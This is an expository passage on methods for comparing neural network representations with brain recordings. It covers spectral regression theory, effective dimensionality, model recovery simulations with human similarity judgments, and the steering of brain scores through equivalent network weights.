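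Storrs and colleagues use two imaginary networks to show how reweighting can remove a difference between models. Both networks detect edges at every angle, but one has equal numbers of units for each angle, while most of the other's units detect a single angle. Their tables of dissimilarities are quite different until the units are reweighted to compensate for the unequal numbers. Voxel regression makes the same kind of adjustment from the start, which removes much of the difference before the score is calculated.

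The reweighted networks also matched V1, so a network with the right weights could match two areas that arrange the 62 images very differently. One person's IT table correlated at 0.38 with the group's average IT table, but at only about 0.16 with the group's V1 table.

The networks scored alike, but with 62 images and a noise ceiling of about 0.4, the comparison could easily have missed real differences between them.

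In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared far more models, 224 in all, with human visual cortex. They ran 1.8 billion regressions and 50,300 similarity analyses, and tried to vary one property of the models at a time. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses almost equally well, as did models trained on images alone and models trained to match images with text. The choice of training images made the largest difference. Many models scored alike even though their representations clearly differed, and the researchers suggest that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible.

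Overfitting doesn't explain the ties. An earlier paper, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (Conwell et al., 2021), compared 72 models across 16 regions of the human visual system and found that fitted weights predicted responses equally well for thousands of new images. Architecture mattered little there too, though the training task did.

Even a language model and a vision model can score alike. Models trained only on text, such as BERT, can predict how the brain responds to a photograph. *Monkey See, Model Knew*, by Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, found that such models predict visual cortex similarly well in humans and macaques. Macaques have no language, so the fit needs an explanation other than the one some researchers have suggested, that language shapes the human visual cortex. Perhaps both text and visual cortex reflect which things in the world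 resemble each other or occur together.

A tie between two models gives no reason to favor either one, and it doesn't show that either is unlike the brain. The measure may be too coarse to separate them, or the models may share whatever the brain data reflect. Storrs and colleagues lean toward the second view because all nine of their networks are deep hierarchies of local filters. Yet networks with equal scores differ in other ways, including how they handle distorted images and how well they agree with human similarity judgments. We can see how such differences can leave the score unchanged by looking at where a regression makes its errors.

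### Splitting the error into patterns

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, adapt a theory from statistical physics that predicts the error of a ridge regression in advance. The prediction depends on how a layer's activations vary across the stimuli, how the brain responses align with that variation, and how many stimuli go into the fit.

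The first step breaks the activations into patterns. With the activations for $P$ stimuli in $X$ and the brain responses in $Y$,

$$XX^\top = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \lambda_i v_i v_i^\top.$$

Each eigenvector $v_i$ is a list with one number per stimulus. One pattern might have positive numbers for animals and negative numbers for objects. Its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the layer's activations follow that pattern. (The earlier formulas used $\lambda$ for the ridge penalty, which is $\alpha$ here.)

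Next, the alignment coefficient measures how much of the brain's response follows the same pattern:

$$W_i = \frac{\lVert Y^\top v_i \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert_F^2}.$$

The coefficients $W_i$ add up to 1. If $W_i$ is 0.3 for the pattern that separates animals from objects, 30% of the response variance lies along that pattern.

The last ingredient is how much of each pattern the regression still gets wrong after $p$ training stimuli:

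$$E_i(p) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + p\lambda_i}\right)^2.$$

All the patterns in a layer share the same $\kappa$ and $\gamma$, which come from

$$\kappa = \alpha + \kappa\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{p\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \frac{p\lambda_i^2}{(p\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}.$$

Because $\lambda_i$ is in the denominator of $E_i$, the regression learns patterns with large eigenvalues from few stimuli and needs many more for the rest. The total error is the sum over all patterns,

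$$E = \sum_i W_i E_i(p),$$

where 0 is a perfect prediction. A layer therefore predicts the brain well if the patterns that dominate its activations also dominate the brain's responses.

Suppose a layer has 10 strong patterns with eigenvalue 100 and 1,000 weak ones with eigenvalue 1, and we fit the regression on 100 stimuli with a negligible penalty. Then $\kappa$ is 1,000 and $\gamma$ is 0.165. The regression's prediction error is 1% of the response variance along each strong pattern and 99% along each weak one.

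The total error now depends on where the brain's responses lie. It also helps to compare this layer with one whose 1,010 patterns are all equally strong. A common measure of how evenly a layer spreads its variance is its effective dimensionality,

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

| Layer | Response variance along the 10 strong patterns | Effective dimensionality | Error |
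|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven, well aligned | 90% | 40 | 0.11 |
| Uneven, poorly aligned | 20% | 40 | 0.79 |
| All patterns equal | none are stronger | 1,010 | 0.90 |

The first two layers have identical eigenvalues, but one has seven times the error of the other. The third has an error of 0.90 regardless of which patterns the brain's responses depend on, because 100 stimuli are too few to learn 1,010 equally strong patterns.

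Canatar and colleagues then describe how the error is spread. They call each term $\widetilde{W}_i = W_i E_i(p)$ an error mode, and summarise the modes by a radius $R$ (unrelated to $R^2$) and a dimension $D$:

$$R = \sqrt{\sum_i \widetilde{W}_i^2}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \widetilde{W}_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \widetilde{W}_i^2}, \qquad E = R\sqrt{D}.$$

A network with a single error mode of 0.5 has $R = 0.5$, $D = 1$ and an error of 0.5. A network with twenty-five modes of 0.02 each has $R = 0.1$, $D = 25$ and the same error, $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$.

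These two networks would tie on any benchmark, but they could still differ in ways that matter for a claim about concepts. If the single mode is the difference between animals and objects, the first network misses that distinction and gets everything else right, while the second could capture almost all of it and be slightly wrong about 24 other modes. $R$ and $D$ don't identify the missing mode, so researchers would still have to look at which stimuli it separates.

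The theory predicts errors well on real data. Canatar and colleagues tested 516 layers from 32 networks on macaque recordings with the same numbers of textures and objects as in Han and colleagues' comparison. The predicted errors accounted for 97% of the variation in the actual errors in V4 and IT, and 90% in V1 and V2. Networks with similar errors varied in $R$ and $D$.

Adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on images altered to make it misclassify them, provides one example. In V2, V4 and IT, an adversarially trained network had about the same error as the standard version, but its error was concentrated in fewer patterns. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a more practical difference. Networks that predict neurons accurately vary dramatically in how well researchers can use them to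 design images that control those neurons.

Canatar and colleagues had expected an even wider range of $R$ and $D$ at each level of error. Instead the networks clustered in one region, and it is unclear whether the cause is a shared feature of their designs or a mathematical constraint. The theory also assumes that brain responses are free of noise, although real responses are noisy.

### Scoring well through breadth

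A network can predict a brain area's responses because it represents the few features the area responds to, or because it represents so many features that those few are almost bound to be included. Suppose neurons in an area respond to 5 of 100 possible image properties. A network that represents 20 of the 100 at random will include one of the five on average, while a network that represents 80 at random will include four. The second network will score much better, although its features weren't chosen to match the brain.

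In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) looked for this effect in 568 layers of convolutional networks, mostly versions of a design called ResNet. They estimated each layer's effective dimensionality from its activations for 10,000 photographs, then used the layer to predict responses at 168 sites in macaque IT. Higher effective dimensionality correlated strongly with better predictions of these responses.

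The result held separately for untrained networks, networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. It also held when the researchers compared only networks at the same layer, where the number of units is identical. They found it in human fMRI data too, and when they used RSA with no fitted weights, but not in macaque V1.

However, an earlier version of the 224-model comparison reported no link between effective dimensionality and brain scores among varied trained networks, and Canatar and colleagues found only a weak one in their data. This is because error also depends on how well a layer is aligned with the brain. In the small example above, the layer with an effective dimensionality of 40 had the lowest error when it was well aligned, but did only a little better than the flat layer when it was not.

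Elmoznino and Bonner reply that architecture affects the eigenvalues in ways unrelated to learning, so researchers should compare dimensionality only among similar networks. They also averaged each filter's output over the image before computing dimensionality, so that it would reflect the variety of features and not their positions. The relation weakened without this averaging.

If they are right, dimensionality helps explain why one ResNet scores higher than another, but it can't by itself explain why a ResNet and a transformer score the same. Dimensionality still affects how we should interpret a high score. Elmoznino and Bonner point out that high-dimensional networks should predict the brain better even if the brain's own representations are low-dimensional. Such a network would contain the brain's features along with many others. That is enough for a linear map to recover the brain's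 features from the network, but not for the brain to predict the network equally well or for their geometries to match.

High dimensionality helps with more than regression. Elmoznino and Bonner also had the networks learn 50 new object categories from 50 images each, and the high-dimensional ones learned them better. A visual system that has to cope with unfamiliar things might well need high dimensionality.

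Bonner's group has since offered an explanation that applies across architectures. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs, tasks and training images. Many dimensions recurred across networks, and these matched human fMRI data best. Reducing a network to fewer than 10 of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

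Very different networks may score alike because they share a small set of dimensions that accounts for most of the measured similarity. The two findings from Bonner's group can both be true, since a network with more dimensions may be more likely to contain the shared ones.

If many networks and the brain all arrive at the same dimensions, those dimensions probably reflect real structure in natural images rather than coincidence. But a brain score then gives little reason to prefer one network over another. It is also poor evidence about fine distinctions, because if fewer than ten dimensions preserve most of a network's similarity to the brain, the network could get many finer concepts wrong and still look similar.

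### Useful features or shared prediction

Language researchers have a similar dispute. Schrimpf and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models match the brain because both predict upcoming words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, propose instead that learning to predict words is one of many ways to discover features useful for language in general.

Antonello and Huth recorded fMRI from five people who each listened to about five hours of stories, and used 97 sets of features to predict the responses. The feature sets came from 14 sources, including word embeddings, language models, two translation models and systems that label parts of speech. They then measured how well each set could predict the next word and how well it could predict the other 96 sets. They call the second measure the set's generality.

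To measure generality, they trained a linear network to compress standard word embeddings into 20 numbers that kept the information needed to reproduce one set of features. They then tried to predict each other set from those 20 numbers. The limit of 20 keeps a large set of features from scoring as more general just because it is large.

| What a set of features predicts well | Correlation with its brain score |
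|---|---|
| The next word | 0.85 |
| The other sets of features | 0.86 |
| Features of an English-to-German translation model | 0.78 |

The difference between the first two correlations is not significant, so the data don't favor generality over prediction. Features that are good for one language task probably tend to be good for others and for predicting the brain. Antonello and Huth included the third correlation as a deliberately absurd case. By the 2021 paper's reasoning, it would suggest that people process English stories in order to translate them into German, which none of the five spoke fluently.

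The 97 feature sets are not independent, since many come from the same model. A set may also look more general if the collection happens to contain many others like it. This weakens the case for generality but does not affect the objection to the 2021 argument.

Antonello and Huth also compared GPT-2's layers. Next-word prediction improves almost steadily from the first layer to the last, but brain scores peaked 60% to 80% of the way through and then dropped. Because an average could hide a few brain areas that do follow the last layer, they combined the 9th and 12th layers of the small GPT-2 model and used variance partitioning. If some area represented the upcoming word as the 12th and final layer does, that layer should have explained variance there that the 9th did not, but it explained no significant additional variance in the brain.

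Supporters of predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input, could reply that the brain might predict ideas rather than particular words, or that prediction might have shaped the language system without producing an explicit guess that fMRI could detect. Antonello and Huth find this plausible, but too vague to test until someone says what it rules out. They argue that brain scores haven't supported predictive coding, because the same scores would be likely if the theory were false, but they don't regard their results as evidence against it.

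### The charge of optimising a proxy

In *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) extend the criticism to the whole practice of judging brain models by predictive accuracy. They argue that neuroscientists never agreed on what makes a model of the brain good, but adopted predictive accuracy as a proxy and then "overfit to this proxy". They open with a case in which the most predictive models did not match key properties of the neural circuit they were supposed to explain.

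They see this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people target it. They think researchers who search for the highest linear score mostly rediscover which features suit linear regression and learn little about brains.

Their first complaint is hard to dispute. A ranking by score doesn't determine which models match the brain's geometry, its units or its use of a category, and a difference of 0.02 between two networks is a poor basis for choosing a theory of vision. But the word "overfit" could mislead, because engineers built most of the networks in these comparisons to recognise objects or process text, without using brain data. Researchers do most of the optimising afterwards, when they choose the best layer of the best network and draw conclusions from its design.

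The second complaint, that scores reflect nothing but how linear regression behaves, is only partly right. The spectral theory shows that a layer's eigenvalues, which are a property of the layer alone, affect its score. But the score also depends on the alignment coefficients, which are determined by the network and the brain together. Canatar and colleagues found that exchanging one network's alignment coefficients for another's can change the score a lot, which would not happen if scores reflected only the regression method.

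### Differences the scores do detect

Canatar and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained copies with random weights. Training clearly reduced the error in V2, V4 and IT, but only slightly in V1. To find out why, they calculated the error of hybrids that combined the eigenvalues of one version of ResNet50 with the alignment coefficients of the other. With the trained version's alignment coefficients, the error in IT was low whichever eigenvalues they used. Training had therefore improved the score by bringing the network's patterns closer to the brain's, as defenders of these scores would hope.

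They made the same kind of hybrid from the first and last layers of all 32 networks. Late layers predict IT better than early layers do, again because of alignment. Early layers predict V1 better because their eigenvalues lower the error, and it hardly mattered which layer supplied the alignment coefficients. So the often-repeated finding that early layers resemble V1 may reflect how those layers spread their variance more than which features they contain, at least for the 135 textures in this dataset.

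The match between layers and brain areas also depends on fitting. In Storrs and colleagues' data, before reweighting, the layer that best matched V1 was on average 59% of the way through the trained networks, and the layer that best matched IT was 56% through, which is no real difference. After reweighting, the figures were 48% for V1 and 70% for IT, in the expected order.

*Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang et al., 2024) found that networks with similar overall scores can match the brain in very different ways. In some, successive layers match successive brain areas, while others follow no such order. Many models lost this order as they grew larger and learned from more data. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, instead followed the brain's order more closely as it was scaled up.

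In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found that modern networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet predicted IT worse. They compared 104 networks on three sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score. In 2014, networks that recognised objects better had also predicted IT better, and many people expected both to keep improving together.

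They found the same trend with 135 networks and a different kind of recording. Two monkeys each viewed only 14 images, but at many positions, so the researchers could map which parts of an image made each neuron respond. A network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted these responses no better than one with 74.3%. A possible reason is that, in these maps, the neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and cues associated with faces, whereas the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks often responded to the background.

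Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks with the neural harmonizer, a method that rewards a network both for recognising objects and for relying on the parts of an image that people find informative. The researchers had identified those parts through an online game covering about 200,000 images. In both monkeys, these six networks predicted the neurons significantly better than any of the 135 others. The result suggests that the accurate networks' weaker predictions were due more to their training than to their architecture. It also shows that networks don't always score alike, since changing what a network relies on changed its score.

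An obvious weakness of the recordings is that they came from parts of IT that respond strongly to faces, and ImageNet has no category for faces. Linsley and colleagues answer that the trend was the same in the three Brain-Score datasets, which came from neurons that respond to objects. Even the harmonized networks explained only 50% to 60% of the variance.

More recent results don't support a general rule that better networks make worse models of the brain. In 2025 Raugel and colleagues trained versions of DINOv3 that differed in size, amount of training and type of image. The largest versions, trained on the kind of photographs people take rather than on satellite or biological images, were the most similar to the human brain. This doesn't directly contradict Linsley and colleagues, who compared accuracy across many families of models and used recordings from single neurons in monkeys, whereas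 Raugel and colleagues varied size and training within one family and used recordings from humans.

As of 2026, across hundreds of models and several types of brain recording, scores rise as models get more training data and computing power, then level off rather than decline. Adding more brain data to the regression raises scores more than either. The spectral theory predicts this gain, because extra stimuli let the regression learn weak patterns it had missed. Extra stimuli can also change which network scores higher, if one matches the brain mainly along its strong patterns and another mainly along its weak ones. A rise in scores over the years may therefore be due as much to more hours of scanning as to better models.

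## Tests in which the right answer is known

Networks can get equal scores because they are alike or because the score is too coarse to separate them. Brain recordings can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows which network, if any, works as the brain does. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the brain with a system they already understand. In a model recovery test, they pick one model from a list, generate data from it, and analyse the data as if they had come from a brain or a person. They fit every model on the list, including the one that generated the data. If the analysis works, that model should score best.

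Recovery accuracy is the share of such tests in which the correct model scores highest. With twenty candidates, guessing would succeed 5% of the time. Avitan and Golan describe recovery accuracy as statistical power (the chance that a study detects a real effect) generalised to choices among more than two options. It also measures how often a wrong model scores highest, a rate that was missing from the Bayesian argument about high scores, which depends on it.

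In an early test of this type, Kornblith and colleagues (2019) took copies of one network that had started from different random weights and checked whether a layer in one copy best matched the same layer in another. CKA, which compares geometry without fitting weights, usually found the right layer, and linear regression did not. But they had not tested the regression on held-out data, and Avitan and Golan point out that overfitting could therefore explain its failure.

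### A network in place of the monkey

Han and colleagues tested on held-out data. They used six networks: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a vision transformer, an MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches through fully connected layers, and CORnet-S, a recurrent network whose connections feed activity back. Each network in turn served as the target, in place of a monkey's brain. The researchers showed it the 3,200 pictures of objects that Brain-Score uses for V4 and IT, and recorded 3,000 units from each layer. They then used ridge regression to predict those units' responses from every layer of every candidate, and kept each candidate's best median correlation.

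The candidate with the target's architecture had learned from the same photographs but started from different random weights, so the two networks were not identical, except in the case of the MLP-Mixer. This test was easier than any experiment on a real brain because the activations contained no noise, the candidates always included the right architecture, and there were 3,000 units, far more than the hundred or so neurons that such experiments typically record from a visual area.

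For most layers, the right architecture scored highest. For several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a wrong architecture scored highest, and for others the right architecture's lead was not statistically significant. In one of the errors, CORnet-S was the best match for ResNet18. A researcher who thought the target was a brain would have concluded that it contained feedback connections, which ResNet18 lacks. Kar and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument about real brains, basing part of their case for recurrent processing in the visual cortex on the higher scores of recurrent networks.

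A defender could reply that the two networks are similar. Each block of a ResNet adds a correction to its input, much as a recurrent network does when it repeats a step. In 2016 Liao and Poggio (who also worked on the recovery study) argued that recurrent networks essentially correspond to ResNets whose layers share their weights. The layers of ResNet18 don't share weights, so the resemblance is partial. Confusing the two networks is a small mistake if the question is roughly how a computation unfolds over several steps, but it gives the wrong answer if the question is whether the system has feedback.

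CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target, though some wrong networks scored nearly as high. When Han and colleagues used all of a layer's units instead of 3,000, the right architecture led by a large margin.

The choice of images mattered too. To measure how clearly the right architecture stood out, the team defined an identifiability index,

$$\frac{\text{score of the right architecture} - \text{average score of the others}}{\text{score of the right architecture} + \text{average score of the others}}.$$

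If the right architecture scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. If they all score the same, it is 0.

The index was lowest for the 135 images of texture and noise that Brain-Score uses for V1 and V2, even in the networks' early layers, which researchers usually compare with those areas. It was higher for the pictures of objects and for two sets of 3,000 photographs, one from ImageNet and one from the web. The web photographs often gave a higher index than the ImageNet ones, even though the targets were trained on ImageNet, so the test images don't have to resemble the training images closely. But the texture set was less than a twentieth the size of the others, which may partly explain its low index.

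In research on real brains, the true model is never among the candidates. At most, researchers can hope that the best-scoring model shares some important design feature with the brain. Han and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which they used each of 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers to predict three targets. None of the 26 had exactly the same architecture as a target. If scores reflect design, convolutional networks should predict a convolutional target better than transformers do.

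The two families' scores did not differ significantly for ten of the target layers with regression and for fifteen with CKA. CKA also no longer had its advantage. Even where the averages differed, individual scores overlapped in almost every layer, so comparing one convolutional network with one transformer could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about the target.

The researchers' optimistic reading of these results is that both methods identify networks reasonably well. More pessimistically, they argue that the conditions were so favourable that the methods should do no better with real neurons, and that poor data can't easily explain the errors.

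### Twenty models and simulated participants

Avitan and Golan brought the test closer to a real experiment by making the data as noisy as human choices. Their twenty vision models had a wide range of designs and had learned from labelled photographs, from images paired with text, or from images alone. They fitted each model to 4.5 million human choices from the THINGS odd-one-out task, using a full matrix of weights, and then used the fitted model as a simulated participant.

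A simulated participant should be as inconsistent as a real one. About 30 people had judged the same 1,000 triplets of images in one part of the THINGS data. The team left out one person at a time and found that the most common choice among the others matched that person's choice 67.8% of the time. They then adjusted the randomness $T$ in each model's softmax until its most likely choice had an average probability of 67.8%. In the earlier example with a dog, a wolf and a chair, raising $T$ from 1 to 1.7 would lower the chance of picking the chair from 84% to 68%. The adjustment gave every simulated participant the same overall consistency, regardless of how well the model predicted real people.

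Each simulation then had four steps:

1. One of the twenty fitted models chose the odd one out in a large set of new triplets, once per triplet.
2. All twenty models started again from their original activations, and the researchers fitted each to these synthetic choices. The generating model lost the weights that had produced the data and had to relearn them.
3. The researchers chose each model's penalty on a separate set of triplets.
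4. They tested every model on images left out of the fitting, repeated this for three splits of the images, and averaged the results.

For each dataset size, every model generated the data in 30 simulations, for a total of 600. The team tried 18 sizes, from 50 to 4.2 million training triplets.

With a few thousand triplets, the model that generated the data ranked first less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, which the paper calls typical of a small-scale experiment, it still ranked first less than half the time. The recovery rate then levelled off and stayed below 80% even with 4.2 million triplets. The final rate is far above the 5% expected from guessing, and it supports the reply that these methods usually work when the true model is a candidate. But 4.2 million judgments is about the size of the whole THINGS dataset, and few other datasets of human similarity judgments are nearly as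 large.

Some models have more units than others, and so more weights to adjust. The team reran the simulations with every model reduced to its 500 strongest directions so that all had the same number of weights, but recovery did not improve.

Avitan and Golan also added ten models, most of them trained on images with text, and recovery fell to about 70%. With this larger set, they could test whether wrong winners are closely related to the right model. They relaxed the rule and counted a simulation as a success if the winner merely had the same type of training or architecture as the generating model.

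| What the winner had to share with the generating model | Successes with 4.2 million triplets |
|---|---|
| Identity | about 70% |
| Type of training (labels, images alone, or images with text) | 73.7% |
| Type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) | 70.3% |

Relaxing the rule hardly helped, so most wrong winners must have differed from the generating model in training, and most must have differed in architecture. Random guessing would get the architecture right half the time. Similarity between the models may excuse the confusion between ResNet18 and CORnet-S, but it doesn't excuse these errors unless the wrong winners resemble the right models in some way that these categories miss.

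### Why a model can lose on its own data

The errors were systematic. A ResNet-50 version of OpenAI's CLIP repeatedly ranked first on data that other models had generated, so a first-place finish by this model is weaker evidence that it generated the data than the overall recovery rate suggests. Four of the twenty models had an average rank worse than second on their own data.

A model can be worse than another model at predicting choices it generated itself. It has the right features, but it has to relearn its weights from noisy choices, under a penalty that favours leaving its geometry unchanged. The difficulty depends on how far the original fit to human choices had moved that geometry. Avitan and Golan measured this shift as 1 minus the correlation between the distances among the images before and after the fit. The last three models in this table often failed to be the best predictors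 of their own data.

| Model | Shift | Effective dimensionality after fitting | Human choices predicted before fitting | After fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 16 | 48% | 60% |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.21 | 50 | 54% | 59% |
| NASNet Large | 0.52 | 118 | 38% | 51% |
| EfficientNet B7 | 0.55 | 218 | 41% | 52% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 0.62 | 53 | 37% | 51% |

The team then looked for properties that explained by how much the generating model beat or lost to each rival. Models that had shifted a lot were harder to recover from their own data and easier to beat as rivals. Models whose fitted activations had high effective dimensionality were also harder to recover, probably because they need more weights that can't be estimated precisely from noisy data. The evidence for the effect of the shift is stronger, because it stayed significant when the researchers replaced effective dimensionality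 with another measure of dimension, while the effect of dimension did not. With only twenty models, neither estimate is precise.

Because the shift is important, it is less obvious which answer is wrong. The team had fitted all the simulated participants to the same human choices, which pulled their geometries toward one another. Data from the fitted Inception-ResNet-v2 therefore reflect a fairly human-like geometry, which CLIP nearly had before fitting. CLIP may well be the right answer if we want to know which network's unmodified geometry is closest to the data, but it is the wrong answer if we want to know which network's features produced the data. Researchers who use the winning network as a theory of how people see are asking about the features.

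### The price of a flexible fit

Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with fits of different flexibility, each time using the same type of fit to generate and analyse the data. The accuracies below are averages over the twenty models on real human choices.

| Matrix fitted to the choices | What the fit can do | Weights for 1,000 units | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | Nothing | 0 | 43.2% |
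| Diagonal | Strengthen or weaken single units | 1,000 | 49.4% |
| 30 columns | Form 30 mixtures of units | 30,000 | 55.7% |
| Full | Mix all units freely | 1,000,000 | 55.5% |

They found that more flexible fits predicted human choices better, but the generating model ranked first less often. Someone who chose a method by predictive accuracy alone would end up with one that is poor at telling models apart. In this table, going from 30 columns to the full matrix doesn't even improve predictions of human choices.

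The design of the test favors the zero-shot condition. With no weights to relearn, the generating model already makes the best possible prediction for every triplet, so another model can beat it only by chance. The success of zero-shot comparison in this test therefore doesn't show that it would find the right model of real people. If people weight the same features differently from a network, it could reject a network that had all the right features.

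These simulations cover one behavioral task. Brain recordings contain continuous responses from many voxels or neurons at once, with noise that is much harder to simulate, and Avitan and Golan say their results don't establish how severe the problem is for neural data. They also call recovery a necessary test but not a sufficient one. A method that fails to find the right model on a list can't be trusted to find the best approximation when the right model is missing, and a method that passes the test might still fail at this harder task.

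### One function, many hidden layers

In a recovery test, a wrong architecture counts as an error, but whether two systems compute the same thing may matter more for a claim about shared concepts. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) examine how far a network's function determines its internal activity. They use a network simple enough to analyse completely, with two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps. For an input $x$, the hidden activity is $h = W_1x$ and the output is $y = W_2h$.

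We can insert any invertible matrix $Q$ between the layers, as long as we also insert its inverse:

$$y = (W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x = W_2W_1x.$$

The hidden activity changes from $h$ to $Qh$, and the output stays exactly the same. Suppose the hidden layer has one unit for "animate" and one for "size", and $Q$ multiplies the second by 10. An elephant and a mouse, which differ only in size, are now ten times as far apart, while the distance between an elephant and a lorry of the same size hasn't changed. The output stays the same because the output layer's weight on "size" is divided by 10.

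RSA would register a large change, but a linear regression can undo any invertible $Q$, so its result would change only through the effect of its penalty. A hidden layer can also carry information that the output ignores, and this does affect regression. Three example networks illustrate this with three independent properties that vary equally: animacy, size and color. A lean animacy network carries only animacy in its hidden layer and outputs it. A broad animacy network has a hidden unit for each property but also outputs only animacy. A lean size network carries and outputs only size.

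| Hidden layer used to predict | Hidden layer predicted | Same output? | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad animacy network | Lean animacy network | Yes | 1 |
| Broad animacy network | Lean size network | No | 1 |
| Lean animacy network | Broad animacy network | Yes | 0.33 |
| Lean animacy network | Lean size network | No | 0 |

The broad network perfectly predicts a network that computes something else, but the lean animacy network accounts for only a third of the variance in a network that computes exactly the same thing as it does.

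Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its geometry, and task-agnostic if the geometry also depends on which of many possible weights the network has. They let networks drift at random through weights that all solved the same task perfectly, and used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. Networks with the same function predicted each other slightly better on average, but the type of representation mattered more. Task-agnostic networks were the best predictors when the two functions differed. Among networks with the same function, scores were lowest when a task-specific network was used to predict a task-agnostic one.

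A network's hidden activity can vary greatly without changing its outputs. In one demonstration, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy. The researchers found weights that kept every output correct while the items' hidden activity, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

Something must limit this freedom in practice, since networks trained separately often end up with similar representations. Of the three possible pressures that Braun and colleagues tested, only resisting noise in the weights forces a network to be task-specific. Performing well on new data and resisting noise in the inputs do not, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$.

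A network with one hidden unit shows why. Let its weights be $a$ and $b$ with $ab = 1$, so that the output equals the input, and add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each weight. For an input of 1, the expected squared error in the output is

$$\sigma^2(a^2+b^2)+\sigma^4.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, weights of 1 and 1 give an error of 0.02, while weights of 10 and 0.1 give an error of 1. In larger networks, the error depends in the same way on the total size of the hidden activity and the output weights. Unused information makes the hidden activity larger, and noise in the output weights lets some of that information affect the output. The networks that resist this noise best therefore represent only the information the task needs, and the task and its data determine the geometry of that representation.

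Defenders of brain scores could use this result. Synapses are noisy and common training methods favour small weights, so brains and networks might both tend towards task-specific representations. A match between their representations would then be better evidence of a shared function. Braun and colleagues suggest this tendency as a reason for the similarities people find, but they warn that only some systems have it and that researchers can't assume it without an argument.

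The proofs apply only to linear networks with two layers, but in nonlinear networks we can also change hidden activity in some of the same ways without changing the output. For example, we can add a hidden unit that responds to anything we choose and set its outgoing weights to zero, as with the parcel sorter's unused "animate" unit. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the researchers reshaped the hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. In further tests on such networks, adding units of this kind made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, as the linear theory predicts.

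### Steering a brain score

In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) changed a large vision model's brain score while barely changing its outputs. Their method measures how sharply a trained network's outputs change as its weights move in different directions. In most directions, the outputs hardly change. The method takes a small step in such directions, corrects any change in the outputs with a few steps of ordinary training, and repeats.

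It can also steer toward a goal. The researchers compute which change in the weights would raise the goal fastest, and split that change into directions. In a direction where the outputs have sensitivity $h_i$, they keep a fraction

$$\frac{1}{1+h_i/\mu}$$

of it, where $\mu$ sets how strict they are. A direction that doesn't affect the outputs keeps all of its change, and one with a sensitivity of $99\mu$ keeps 1%.

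In an appendix, the researchers target the Brain-Score for macaque IT, which is based on 168 recording sites and 3,200 images of objects. The official score is the median correlation across the sites from a partial least squares regression, divided by a noise ceiling of 0.82. The researchers guided their work with a simpler score based on ridge regression, then measured how the official score changed.

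They began with the top model on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, a vision transformer with 86 million weights, and steered one copy down and another up. They did the same with a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, which had the lowest score of the seven models they compared.

| Network | Tested on | Steered down | Steered up | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top model | Images and sites used for steering | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.101 |
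| Top model | New images and new sites | | | 0.039 |
| ViT-S/16 | New images | 0.546 | 0.627 | 0.081 |

The scores of the seven models, which have different architectures, spanned only 0.075, so steering one network could change its score by more than switching to a different architecture would. The steered networks still gave the same top label as the original on at least 94% of images, and their scores for V1, V2 and V4 hardly changed. Huang and colleagues conclude that a network's brain score depends partly on which of many equivalent solutions its training happened to reach, not only on its architecture, training objective and data.

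For new images and new sites, the range shrinks to 0.039, about half the spread between models, so much of the earlier range came from fitting the original recordings. Even the smaller range is large compared with the gaps between many networks on a leaderboard. If having a concept is a matter of how a system sorts things, then the two steered copies of the top model have nearly the same concepts, yet one scores as considerably more brain-like than the other.

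Measures of geometry can be tested in the same way. In the main experiment with ViT-S/16, the researchers steered the network away from its original geometry, as measured by CKA. The weights changed by 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. Yet the steered network's CKA with the original was lower than that of any of seven separately trained models, and lower even than that of an untrained network. Random noise in the weights that lowered accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98, so damage to the network doesn't explain the result. In another run, the researchers steered ViT-S toward a larger transformer and raised the average CKA between them from 0.78 to 0.96, while ViT-S kept 96% of its predictions on the images used to hold its outputs fixed.

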